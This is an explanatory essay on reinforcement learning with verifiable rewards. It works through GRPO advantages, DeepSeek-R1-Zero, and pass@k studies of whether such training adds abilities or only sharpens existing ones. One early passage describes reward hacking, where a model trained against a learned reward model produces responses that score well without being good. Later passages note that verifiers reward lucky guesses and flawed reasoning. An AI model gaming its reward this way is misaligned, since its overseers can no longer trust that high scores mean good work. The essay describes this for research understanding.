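# Do language models trained with verifiable rewards lack something essential to intelligence?

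## The question, and how training with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model by having it attempt tasks, checking its answers with a program, and adjusting the model towards the attempts that passed. It follows a far longer stage in which the model learns to predict text written by people. Since late 2024, developers have trained their strongest models this way, with large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this sequence leaves out something that intelligence requires, such as an understanding of what words mean, contact with the physical world, or the ability to keep learning from one's own actions. Much of the disagreement depends on what RLVR does to a model, and its central step is simple enough to work through by hand.

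### From predicting text to checking answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The first stage of training, called pretraining, runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. Pretraining minimises the average of −log π_θ(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}), where π_θ is the model with weights θ and y_t is the token at position t. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pretrained a base model with 671 billion weights on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books.

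Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to answer questions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, noticed that base models often respond to a bare question with unformatted or nonsensical text, yet solve hard problems if they get enough attempts. Base models have the ability in some sense, but it is unreliable.

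Fine-tuning on examples usually comes next. The developer collects prompts and the responses it wants, then continues training by the same rule on this small, carefully chosen set. Pretraining and fine-tuning are both imitation learning, because the model learns to reproduce what somebody else has produced. DeepSeek's researchers argued that the solutions people write down tend to leave out the reflection and checking that went into them, and that a model that learns only from such examples cannot surpass the people who wrote them.

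Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes beyond imitation by training the model on its own responses. People choose which of two responses they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to favour responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only estimates what people like, long training can lead the language model to produce responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and DeepSeek's team gave it as the reason for not using reward models in its reasoning tasks.

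RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a number with an answer key, running code against tests, or verifying a formal proof. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* for the last stage of an openly published training recipe, after fine-tuning on examples and on preferences. For a prompt x and a response y, the verifier V returns a reward r = V(x, y), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average reward over all the prompts.

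A model can practise only the tasks that a verifier can check. DeepSeek's reasoning tasks included 26,000 mathematics questions with a known final answer, 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places, but it did not score the content of the reasoning.

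### One training step

Suppose the model attempts one mathematics problem eight times. Each attempt, called a rollout, runs from the prompt to the final answer and includes a chain of thought, which is the working the model writes before it answers. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the rollouts differ. The verifier marks each rollout 1 or 0, and the training algorithm must then use these marks to change the weights.

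The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, found it in most RLVR systems. GRPO gives every attempt an "advantage", a number that expresses how the attempt did relative to the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Say two of the eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and a wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones cancel exactly, as they always do. The same sum for other groups of eight gives these values:

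| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none right | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 |

A rare success therefore gets a large advantage and a routine one a small advantage. The weight update then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to the attempt's advantage. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected. To keep the changes modest, the training method caps the effect of any single update on a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. The process then repeats with other problems for thousands of steps.

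An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an unfinished response will turn out. GRPO uses the comparison among the eight attempts instead. Removing the second network roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

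Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation in the last column of the table also sets the strength of the update. In the worked example, the eight contributions average to (2 × 1.73 × s₊ − 6 × 0.58 × s₋) / 8, or 0.43 × (s₊ − s₋), where s₊ is the average direction in weight space that makes the right attempts more probable and s₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. The difference s₊ − s₋ gives the direction of the update, towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones, and the factor 0.43 is the standard deviation. The update is strongest when half of the attempts succeed, because the standard deviation is then largest.

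When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem does not change the weights. The same happens when all eight succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is less than 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, about 66 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, and about 92 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured success rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a public collection, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would provide no training signal.

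As a partial remedy, *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, proposed discarding the unanimous groups and drawing more problems until the batch contains only mixed ones. The system reached the same performance sooner with this filter. But the model must attempt a problem before anyone can tell that its group is unanimous, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, points out that the discarded attempts still use compute.

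A problem that the model never solves provides no training signal, whatever filter is used. Practice on easier problems may bring it within reach, but at the start of RLVR the first success can only come from what the model learned before. DeepSeek explains its own success in a similar way. It says that its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and so many worked examples of reasoning that the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

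### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The main evidence for the method came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experiment that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September. The setup was unusually simple. The team started from the base model and skipped fine-tuning on examples because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to reason before answering, and they calculated rewards using only rules.

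In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent at the start of training to 77.9 per cent at the end. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent, well above the average of the human competitors.

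The responses also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly went back over its work, tried alternatives and checked results, although the team did not directly reward any of these habits. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. Some of the improvement depended on how much the model was allowed to write. When the team doubled the maximum response length after step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped.

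The second stage used no human solutions, but the base model had already been trained on a large amount of human reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned from other AI systems. The experiment shows that a verifier and a great many attempts can make an unreliable ability fairly dependable, but it cannot show that RLVR would produce that ability in a model that hadn't been trained on such text.

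The gains were also narrow. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it also performed to a limited standard in writing and in answering factual questions on any topic. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, was fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, trained with RLVR, fine-tuned again on some 800,000 samples, and finally trained with reinforcement learning that mixed verifiers with reward models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 per cent and R1 scored 87.6. In the mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8, less than two points above R1-Zero.

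By late 2026 the method is standard at a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls reinforcement learning the central paradigm for advancing large models. Xiaomi's run used about 25,000 rollouts per step, 49 times as many as R1-Zero's, and cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. The training now includes long software and computer security tasks, in which the model uses tools over many turns before its work is checked.

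### What might be missing

Whether models trained this way lack something essential to intelligence involves two questions, whether something is missing and whether its absence limits what the models can do. A pocket calculator does not understand numbers in the ordinary sense, yet it multiplies perfectly well. A driver who has never seen snow also lacks something, and will drive worse on an icy road because of it. Critics of the training method sometimes mean a lack that leaves performance intact, like the calculator's, and sometimes one that limits it, like the driver's. Evidence that would settle one claim may have no bearing on the other.

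One criticism is that models trained with RLVR cannot acquire abilities that the base model did not have, because RLVR selects among attempts that the model already makes. Another is that they lack skill at work that cannot be checked automatically. No program can determine whether an essay is wise or a business plan is sound, so practice against a verifier cannot train a model for such work directly. A third is that the models do not understand what they produce, because a model can predict words and pass checks by relying on surface patterns.

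The remaining two concern the model's relation to the world. Some researchers hold that the meaning of words and the content of common sense come from seeing, touching and moving around, and that a model trained on text has only other people's descriptions of these experiences. Others emphasize learning from one's own actions. An RLVR model does learn from its own attempts during training, but this learning ordinarily stops when the developer releases the model, whereas a person keeps learning from experience.

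These complaints concern different parts of the training recipe, which keeps changing. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for instance, was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens of text alone, then on a final 3 trillion that combined text with images, video and sound. The objection that models learn only from text therefore applies less to it than to R1-Zero. Critics disagree about whether recorded images count as contact with the world.

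Writers on RLVR often conflate three claims that cut across the list. The strongest is that there are things the method cannot train a model to do, however long the training lasts. Yue and colleagues come close to this claim. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They were describing current methods and hoped that other methods would do better, for instance by letting a model interact with an environment over many turns. Guo and colleagues instead think that imitating people limits a model, and that reinforcement learning removes this limit wherever a verifier can evaluate the task, however hard the task is for humans. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Hidden Costs and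 Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found experiments on both sides, with the results depending heavily on the strength of the base model and on how each team measured performance.

A weaker claim is that the method works but is wasteful. The unanimous groups are one example. Another is that a pass-or-fail reward treats elegant and clumsy solutions alike, which is why Xiaomi now uses additional graders to compare the passing solutions in a group. Waste makes an ability more expensive to train but not impossible, and better algorithms or more money can make up for it. Yue and colleagues also make this claim. They tested six algorithms and found that all of them fell far short of exploiting what the base model could already do. A reader can accept that finding without accepting the claim that there is a ceiling.

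Another claim is that RLVR yields performance without understanding. Some descriptions of the method assert the opposite. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), for example, says that a reward anchored in verifiable truth pushes a model "toward genuine procedural understanding". That needs an argument, because a verifier that checks only the final answer will reward a lucky guess as readily as a sound derivation. DeepSeek's paper on R1 is more careful, warning that the vivid, first-person style of the model's reasoning mainly reflects its engineers' choices and is not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

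The claim that these models lack understanding has two versions, which need different evidence. In the first version, the lack will show in behaviour, so a model that does not understand a problem should fail when someone changes it in a way that would not trouble a person who did. Experiments can test this. In the second version, a model may lack understanding however well it performs. No benchmark score could count against that view, so the case for it has to rest on an account of what understanding is, perhaps together with evidence about what happens inside the network.

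## Whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

A model trained with RLVR solves far more problems on the first attempt than its base model does. It may have learned to solve problems the base model couldn't, or it may now reliably solve problems the base model solved only occasionally. Single-attempt accuracy rises either way, so researchers let both models try each problem many times to tell the two apart.

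### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One could estimate it by drawing k attempts and looking for a success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Researchers instead draw a larger number of attempts n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Take the earlier example of eight attempts, two of them right. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these choices contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 per cent. By the same formula pass@1 is 25 per cent and pass@2 is 46 per cent. From k = 7 onwards it is 100 per cent, because only six attempts failed. A tempting shortcut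 is to put the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, which gives 68 per cent, but this shortcut comes out too low on average. The formula with selections is right on average, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimator.

A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems, and a model that scores lower than another at small k can score higher at large k. For example, a steady model might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while an erratic model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the steady model scores 50 per cent and the erratic model scores 5 per cent. With 14 attempts, the erratic model is just ahead at 51 per cent, and with 100 attempts it scores 99 per cent, while the steady model still scores 50 per cent.

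The erratic model is useful only if someone can pick out the right attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes, but someone who asks for legal advice gets one answer and has to rely on it. Yue and colleagues therefore used pass@k to find the limit of what a model can do, not to judge how useful it is.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

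Their April 2025 study compared base models with RLVR-trained versions that other teams had released. Most of the mathematics models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and one was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The study used six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per problem on some and up to 1,024 on others. The base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

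With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in geometry problems with pictures.

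They also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

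Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a model with a thousand attempts may guess the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to problems with a success rate below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not explain the GSM8K result, but six AIME problems are too few to conclude much about hard mathematics.

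One of their own training runs, on a 7-billion-weight model, shows how the two measures move apart. All figures are percentages:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
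| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy more than doubled and pass@256 barely changed. After that, the model kept improving on the training problems, but on held-out problems its single-attempt accuracy rose only 3 points and its pass@256 fell by more than 4.

The paper's summary says that base models consistently score higher at large k, which slightly overstates its results. After 150 training steps, the six versions, each trained with a different algorithm, scored between 96.4 and 97.4 per cent at k = 256 on MATH500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, while the base model scored 96.2. Three of the six also scored higher than the base model on the held-out problems in the table, by less than a percentage point. These tiny differences are compatible with the view that RLVR adds no abilities, but they don't show that it always takes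 some away.

Training can take abilities away by making rare methods rarer. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a common method, which succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts, or by a rare one, which succeeds in 1 per cent. In a group of eight attempts, the common method succeeds at least once about 83 per cent of the time, and the rare one about 8 per cent. Most updates therefore strengthen only the common method, and the rare one falls further behind. Once the common method works almost every time, little probability is left for anything else. This does no harm on this problem, but the rare method may be the only one that works on another.

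In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) call this distribution sharpening, and define it as growth in the ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions. They propose steering training towards weights where small changes barely affect the reward, and report a higher pass@256 without lowering single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly so that its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still trailed the base model, so reduced variety is only part of the explanation.

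Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model that had learned by imitating R1's written solutions, a procedure called distillation. It outperformed its base model at every k, so the limit on RLVR is not due to the size of the network. The same network could hold more ability than RLVR had drawn out of it, provided that a stronger model supplied the solutions. Their explanation is that a language model has so many possible responses, nearly all of them nonsense, that it can only explore close to what pretraining has made probable. A program that learns the board game Go from scratch faces far fewer possible moves and can improve without a teacher.

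### Which problems a model gains and which it loses

A model that learns to solve ten problems but stops solving ten others keeps the same average score. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore sorted the questions by whether only the trained model, only the model it started from, both, or neither had solved them at least once. They allowed far more attempts than Yue and colleagues had, up to 8,192 for mathematics and up to 16,384 for some puzzles.

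*The Invisible Leash* mainly tested ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its developers, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, dispute that the base model's abilities set a ceiling on what RLVR can achieve. They argue that earlier studies looked at fields such as mathematics, which the base model had already practiced a lot, and that RLVR can add much more on unfamiliar tasks. They trained ProRL for much longer than usual. To keep it exploring, they discarded groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far the model can change with a more recent one. ProRL and *The Invisible Leash* share four authors, so the test was not hostile.

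| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

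Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to luck, because a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts will sometimes miss it in a fresh batch of 8,000. Luck could easily account for 16 gains against 23 losses, but it cannot account for 48 against 175. Most of these starting models had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions or from similar material. ProRL began from a small model distilled from R1. The table therefore shows what RLVR adds to such a model, which may differ from what it adds to a plain base model.

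Training can make a model much more reliable at puzzles it could already solve. On a hard version of graph colouring, in which a solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour, the starting model succeeded in 12 per cent of single attempts and ProRL in 96 per cent. This is a large improvement for anyone using the model, but the pass@2048 score did not change because both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

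On another puzzle, which involved counting the legs of a group of animals, ProRL led by 28 per cent to 4 at one attempt but trailed by 30 per cent to 40 at 1,024 attempts. On three kinds of puzzle, including a larger graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. This partly supports ProRL's developers. New successes made up 3.6 per cent of version 2's successes outside mathematics but only 0.7 per cent in mathematics, so unfamiliar tasks did leave more room for gains.

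Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by RLVR. On Minerva, RLVR scored 41 per cent with one attempt and imitation scored 36. With 256 attempts, imitation scored 67 per cent, the untrained model 63 and RLVR 55. Imitation kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four. Further training therefore does not have to reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

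One study tracked a single RLVR run over 300 steps and found that some gains did not last. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained the ability to solve 13 and lost the ability to solve 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had kept only 5 gains and lost 61 problems. On the 2025 AIME, it did better than at the start for part of the run but worse at the end. Longer training does not by itself expand the range of problems a model can solve, although ProRL's additional measures may make a difference.

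### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts any attempt with the right final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this overstates the ability of base models, which often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if the chain of thought is also correct. The formula is the same, except that c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If only one of the two right answers in the earlier example was reached by sound reasoning, the score for k = 4 drops from 79 per cent to 1 − 35/70, or 50 per cent.

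Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with the version the DAPO team had trained, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. That was too many solutions for people to read, so they used another language model, with 8 billion weights, to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. They reported results under a strict, a lenient and a majority rule, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

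The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model's training ended before that exam. The difference was less apparent on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training on math problems with whole-number answers, which are quite different from Minerva's physics problems.

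They also offer a theorem to explain why checking only the answer should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that an attempt with sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an attempt with unsound reasoning. If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

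unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Suppose 20 per cent of attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.44. Sound attempts receive an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, although the verifier does not check the reasoning.

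The argument depends on α being larger than β, and Wen and colleagues admit that it can fail when a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers. The theorem also doesn't cover problems for which the model never reasons soundly (p = 0), because there is no sound reasoning to strengthen. It explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent, which Yue and colleagues could accept. The evidence against their position is the measured difference at 1,024 attempts.

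That evidence is suggestive but narrow, because it comes from one pair of models and two 30-problem exams. The definition of correct reasoning includes completeness, so a base model that skips obvious steps may fail the test even when its method is right. The judge is also a reasoning model and may give higher marks to solutions written in the style that RLVR encourages. Human readers in the earlier study found sound solutions from the base model for most of the hard problems they checked, though that study used a smaller model and a weaker RLVR run. If mathematicians graded both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them, the results would settle more than another automatic judge's would.

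Programming should allow a cleaner comparison, because a program that passes thorough tests is rarely a lucky guess, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones on code as well. The AceReason-Nemotron paper, which Wen and colleagues cite in support, reported significant gains up to k = 1,024, most clearly on a recent set of programming problems. Yet the 7-billion-weight AceReason model in the table above lost twice as many questions as it gained across all the benchmarks. A model can solve a wider range of problems on one kind of task while losing ground on others, a difference that general claims about "reasoning" leave out.

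### Help with problems that no attempt solves

Plain RLVR gets no training signal from a problem if every attempt at it fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to supply the missing signal in three rounds of training. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem up to 256 times. The researchers then pick a few problems that it solves very rarely or only just fails to solve, and a teacher model writes solutions to them. The model learns to imitate these solutions, between 20 and 43 per round, and then trains with ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

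They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and on MATH500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. The published totals imply that in 38 other cases a model could no longer solve a problem it had solved before, so gains outnumbered losses by about six to one. In the table above, losses outnumbered gains for every model.

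This would be the strongest evidence that training with verifiable rewards can widen a model's range, except that the model also learned by imitating the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues did not measure what this imitation achieves without the reinforcement learning that follows. Thirty worked solutions seem too few to teach much mathematics directly, but they could change how a model approaches a problem, for instance by teaching it to check its work halfway, which the researchers explicitly told the teacher to do.

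The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models is the 8-billion-weight model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge solutions to AIME problems. In this study it solved none of the 2024 problems at the first attempt, and only 17 per cent of them within 256 attempts. The test conditions, such as a limit on response length, may have lowered its score, and training could raise the score by adapting the model to those conditions. The paper also gives two single-attempt scores for the same trained model on MATH500, 67.0 and 60.4 per cent. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

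Plain RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points, but results varied widely across the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. Pass@256 rose in seven, fell in six, and stayed the same in two, with changes ranging from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 18. A study of only one or two models could therefore have found either that plain RLVR raises pass@256 or that it lowers it.

### A solution in twenty steps

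It is hard to tell a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable, though the dispute assumes that one can. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps, all of which must be right. A base model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time solves the problem with probability 0.1^20, or once in 10^20 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent of the time.

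| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

No pass@k test would find the base model's solution, whether it allowed 1,024 attempts or a billion. The base model would score zero, and the trained model would appear to have a wholly new ability, even though the training introduced no step that the base model lacked. A sceptic can therefore accept all of ProRL's new successes and still deny that they are new in any interesting sense.

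Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this does happen. They took R1's solutions to olympiad problems that ProRL could solve but its starting model could not, and calculated the probability each model gave the text. The geometric mean probability per token was about 71 per cent under the starting model and about 78 per cent under ProRL. Over a solution of 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the whole text about 10^42 times more probable, though this figure refers to that exact text, and a model can write a correct solution in many other ways. For olympiad problems that neither model could solve, ProRL gave the reference solutions a lower probability than the starting model did. ProRL's new successes thus came on problems the starting model was already close to solving.

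In ordinary usage, raising the success rate from 10 to 95 per cent per step counts as adding an ability. We would say that a pupil had learned long division if she went from getting each step right one time in ten to getting nearly every step right. A model does not already have an ability just because it gives a correct solution some positive probability, since a language model gives every possible text some positive probability, including a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they argue from what base models achieve in a realistic number of attempts. The 20-step solution is new by that standard.

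The sceptic still has a point about where the ability comes from, because someone who could check each step separately would get the solution from the base model in about 200 tries, ten for each step. Checking would not help if a step required an idea that the base model never produced. There is good evidence that RLVR increases the reliability of steps that the base model already takes sometimes, and reliable steps make long combinations possible. But none of these studies shows RLVR finding a step that the base model could never take. Pass@k could not show this, because all 8,192 attempts may fail due to either one impossible step or twenty difficult ones.

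The example also shows why the choice of practice problems matters so much. A model with a success rate of 10 per cent per step will never solve the 20-step problem in training, so it will never be rewarded for it. On a two-step problem it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8 per cent of the time. Those rewards can raise the success rate per step. At 50 per cent per step, the model solves five-step problems 3 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent it solves ten-step problems 11 per cent of the time. If the same kinds of step recur from problem to problem, the model can learn to solve long problems by practising on short ones, without a teacher. If the training set jumps from easy problems to 20-step ones, the model will learn nothing from the 20-step problems, and a researcher may mistake a gap in the problem set for a limit of the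 method.

Real solutions are more complicated than this. Steps differ greatly in difficulty, and models go back and correct some of their mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A model that learns to correct its errors may improve more than one that only learns to make fewer.

### From small models to frontier models

The models in all these comparisons have between 1 and 32 billion weights, while R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion. The training runs were also short. The run by Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. That is about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number used to train R1-Zero. Xiaomi's 2026 run, at 25,000 attempts per step, would reach 460,000 in about 18 steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake its base model.

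The effect of model size is hard to predict. A stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives RLVR more successes to reinforce and more known steps to combine. It also leaves fewer problems on which a gain could appear. Some of the starting models already solve 96 to 99 per cent of MATH500 in 256 attempts, so training can add very little there. In the table of gains and losses, the 14-billion-weight models lose far fewer questions than the 1.5-billion-weight ones, and gain fewer too. Their training methods and starting points also differ, so the table does not show that size is the cause.

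The tasks in these studies differ from those in frontier training even more than the models do. In most of the studies, a model received a question with a short answer and responded once, without tools. In the long software tasks of frontier training, the environment can provide information that was not in the pretraining text. A model that sees why its program crashed does not have to find the whole solution among the texts it was already likely to produce. The results Yue and colleagues found for short questions give little reason to expect the same ceiling on these longer tasks, but none of the experiments rules it out.

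A direct test on a frontier model would require its base model, which outsiders can sample only if the developer releases it, and thousands of attempts at tasks that may each take hours. It would also need problems hard enough for the base model to fail. Unsolved questions in mathematics meet that condition best, though even a new proof may be a new combination of familiar steps. For now, the small-model studies suggest that the gains from RLVR will be largest where the base model already gets each part of a task right some of the time, and that a model trained on a narrow set of problems may lose some of the rarer solutions it started with.

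## How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, whether the attempt is fifty tokens long or fifty thousand. Pretraining provides feedback on every token, by comparing the model's prediction with the actual next token. Some writers conclude that RLVR can add only a little to a model, and that nearly everything the model can do comes from imitating text. They are right about the difference in feedback, but their conclusion also depends on how much a model needs to learn before it improves.

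### One bit per attempt

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the verdict provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits. At a success rate of 25 per cent, this is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. Spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, it comes to 0.00008 bits per token. The most a verdict can provide is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely.

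Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast and writes about AI on its site, compared learning from a pass-or-fail reward with being shown the right answer, as happens in pretraining. If the answer is a single token to which the model gave probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits of information.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
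| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

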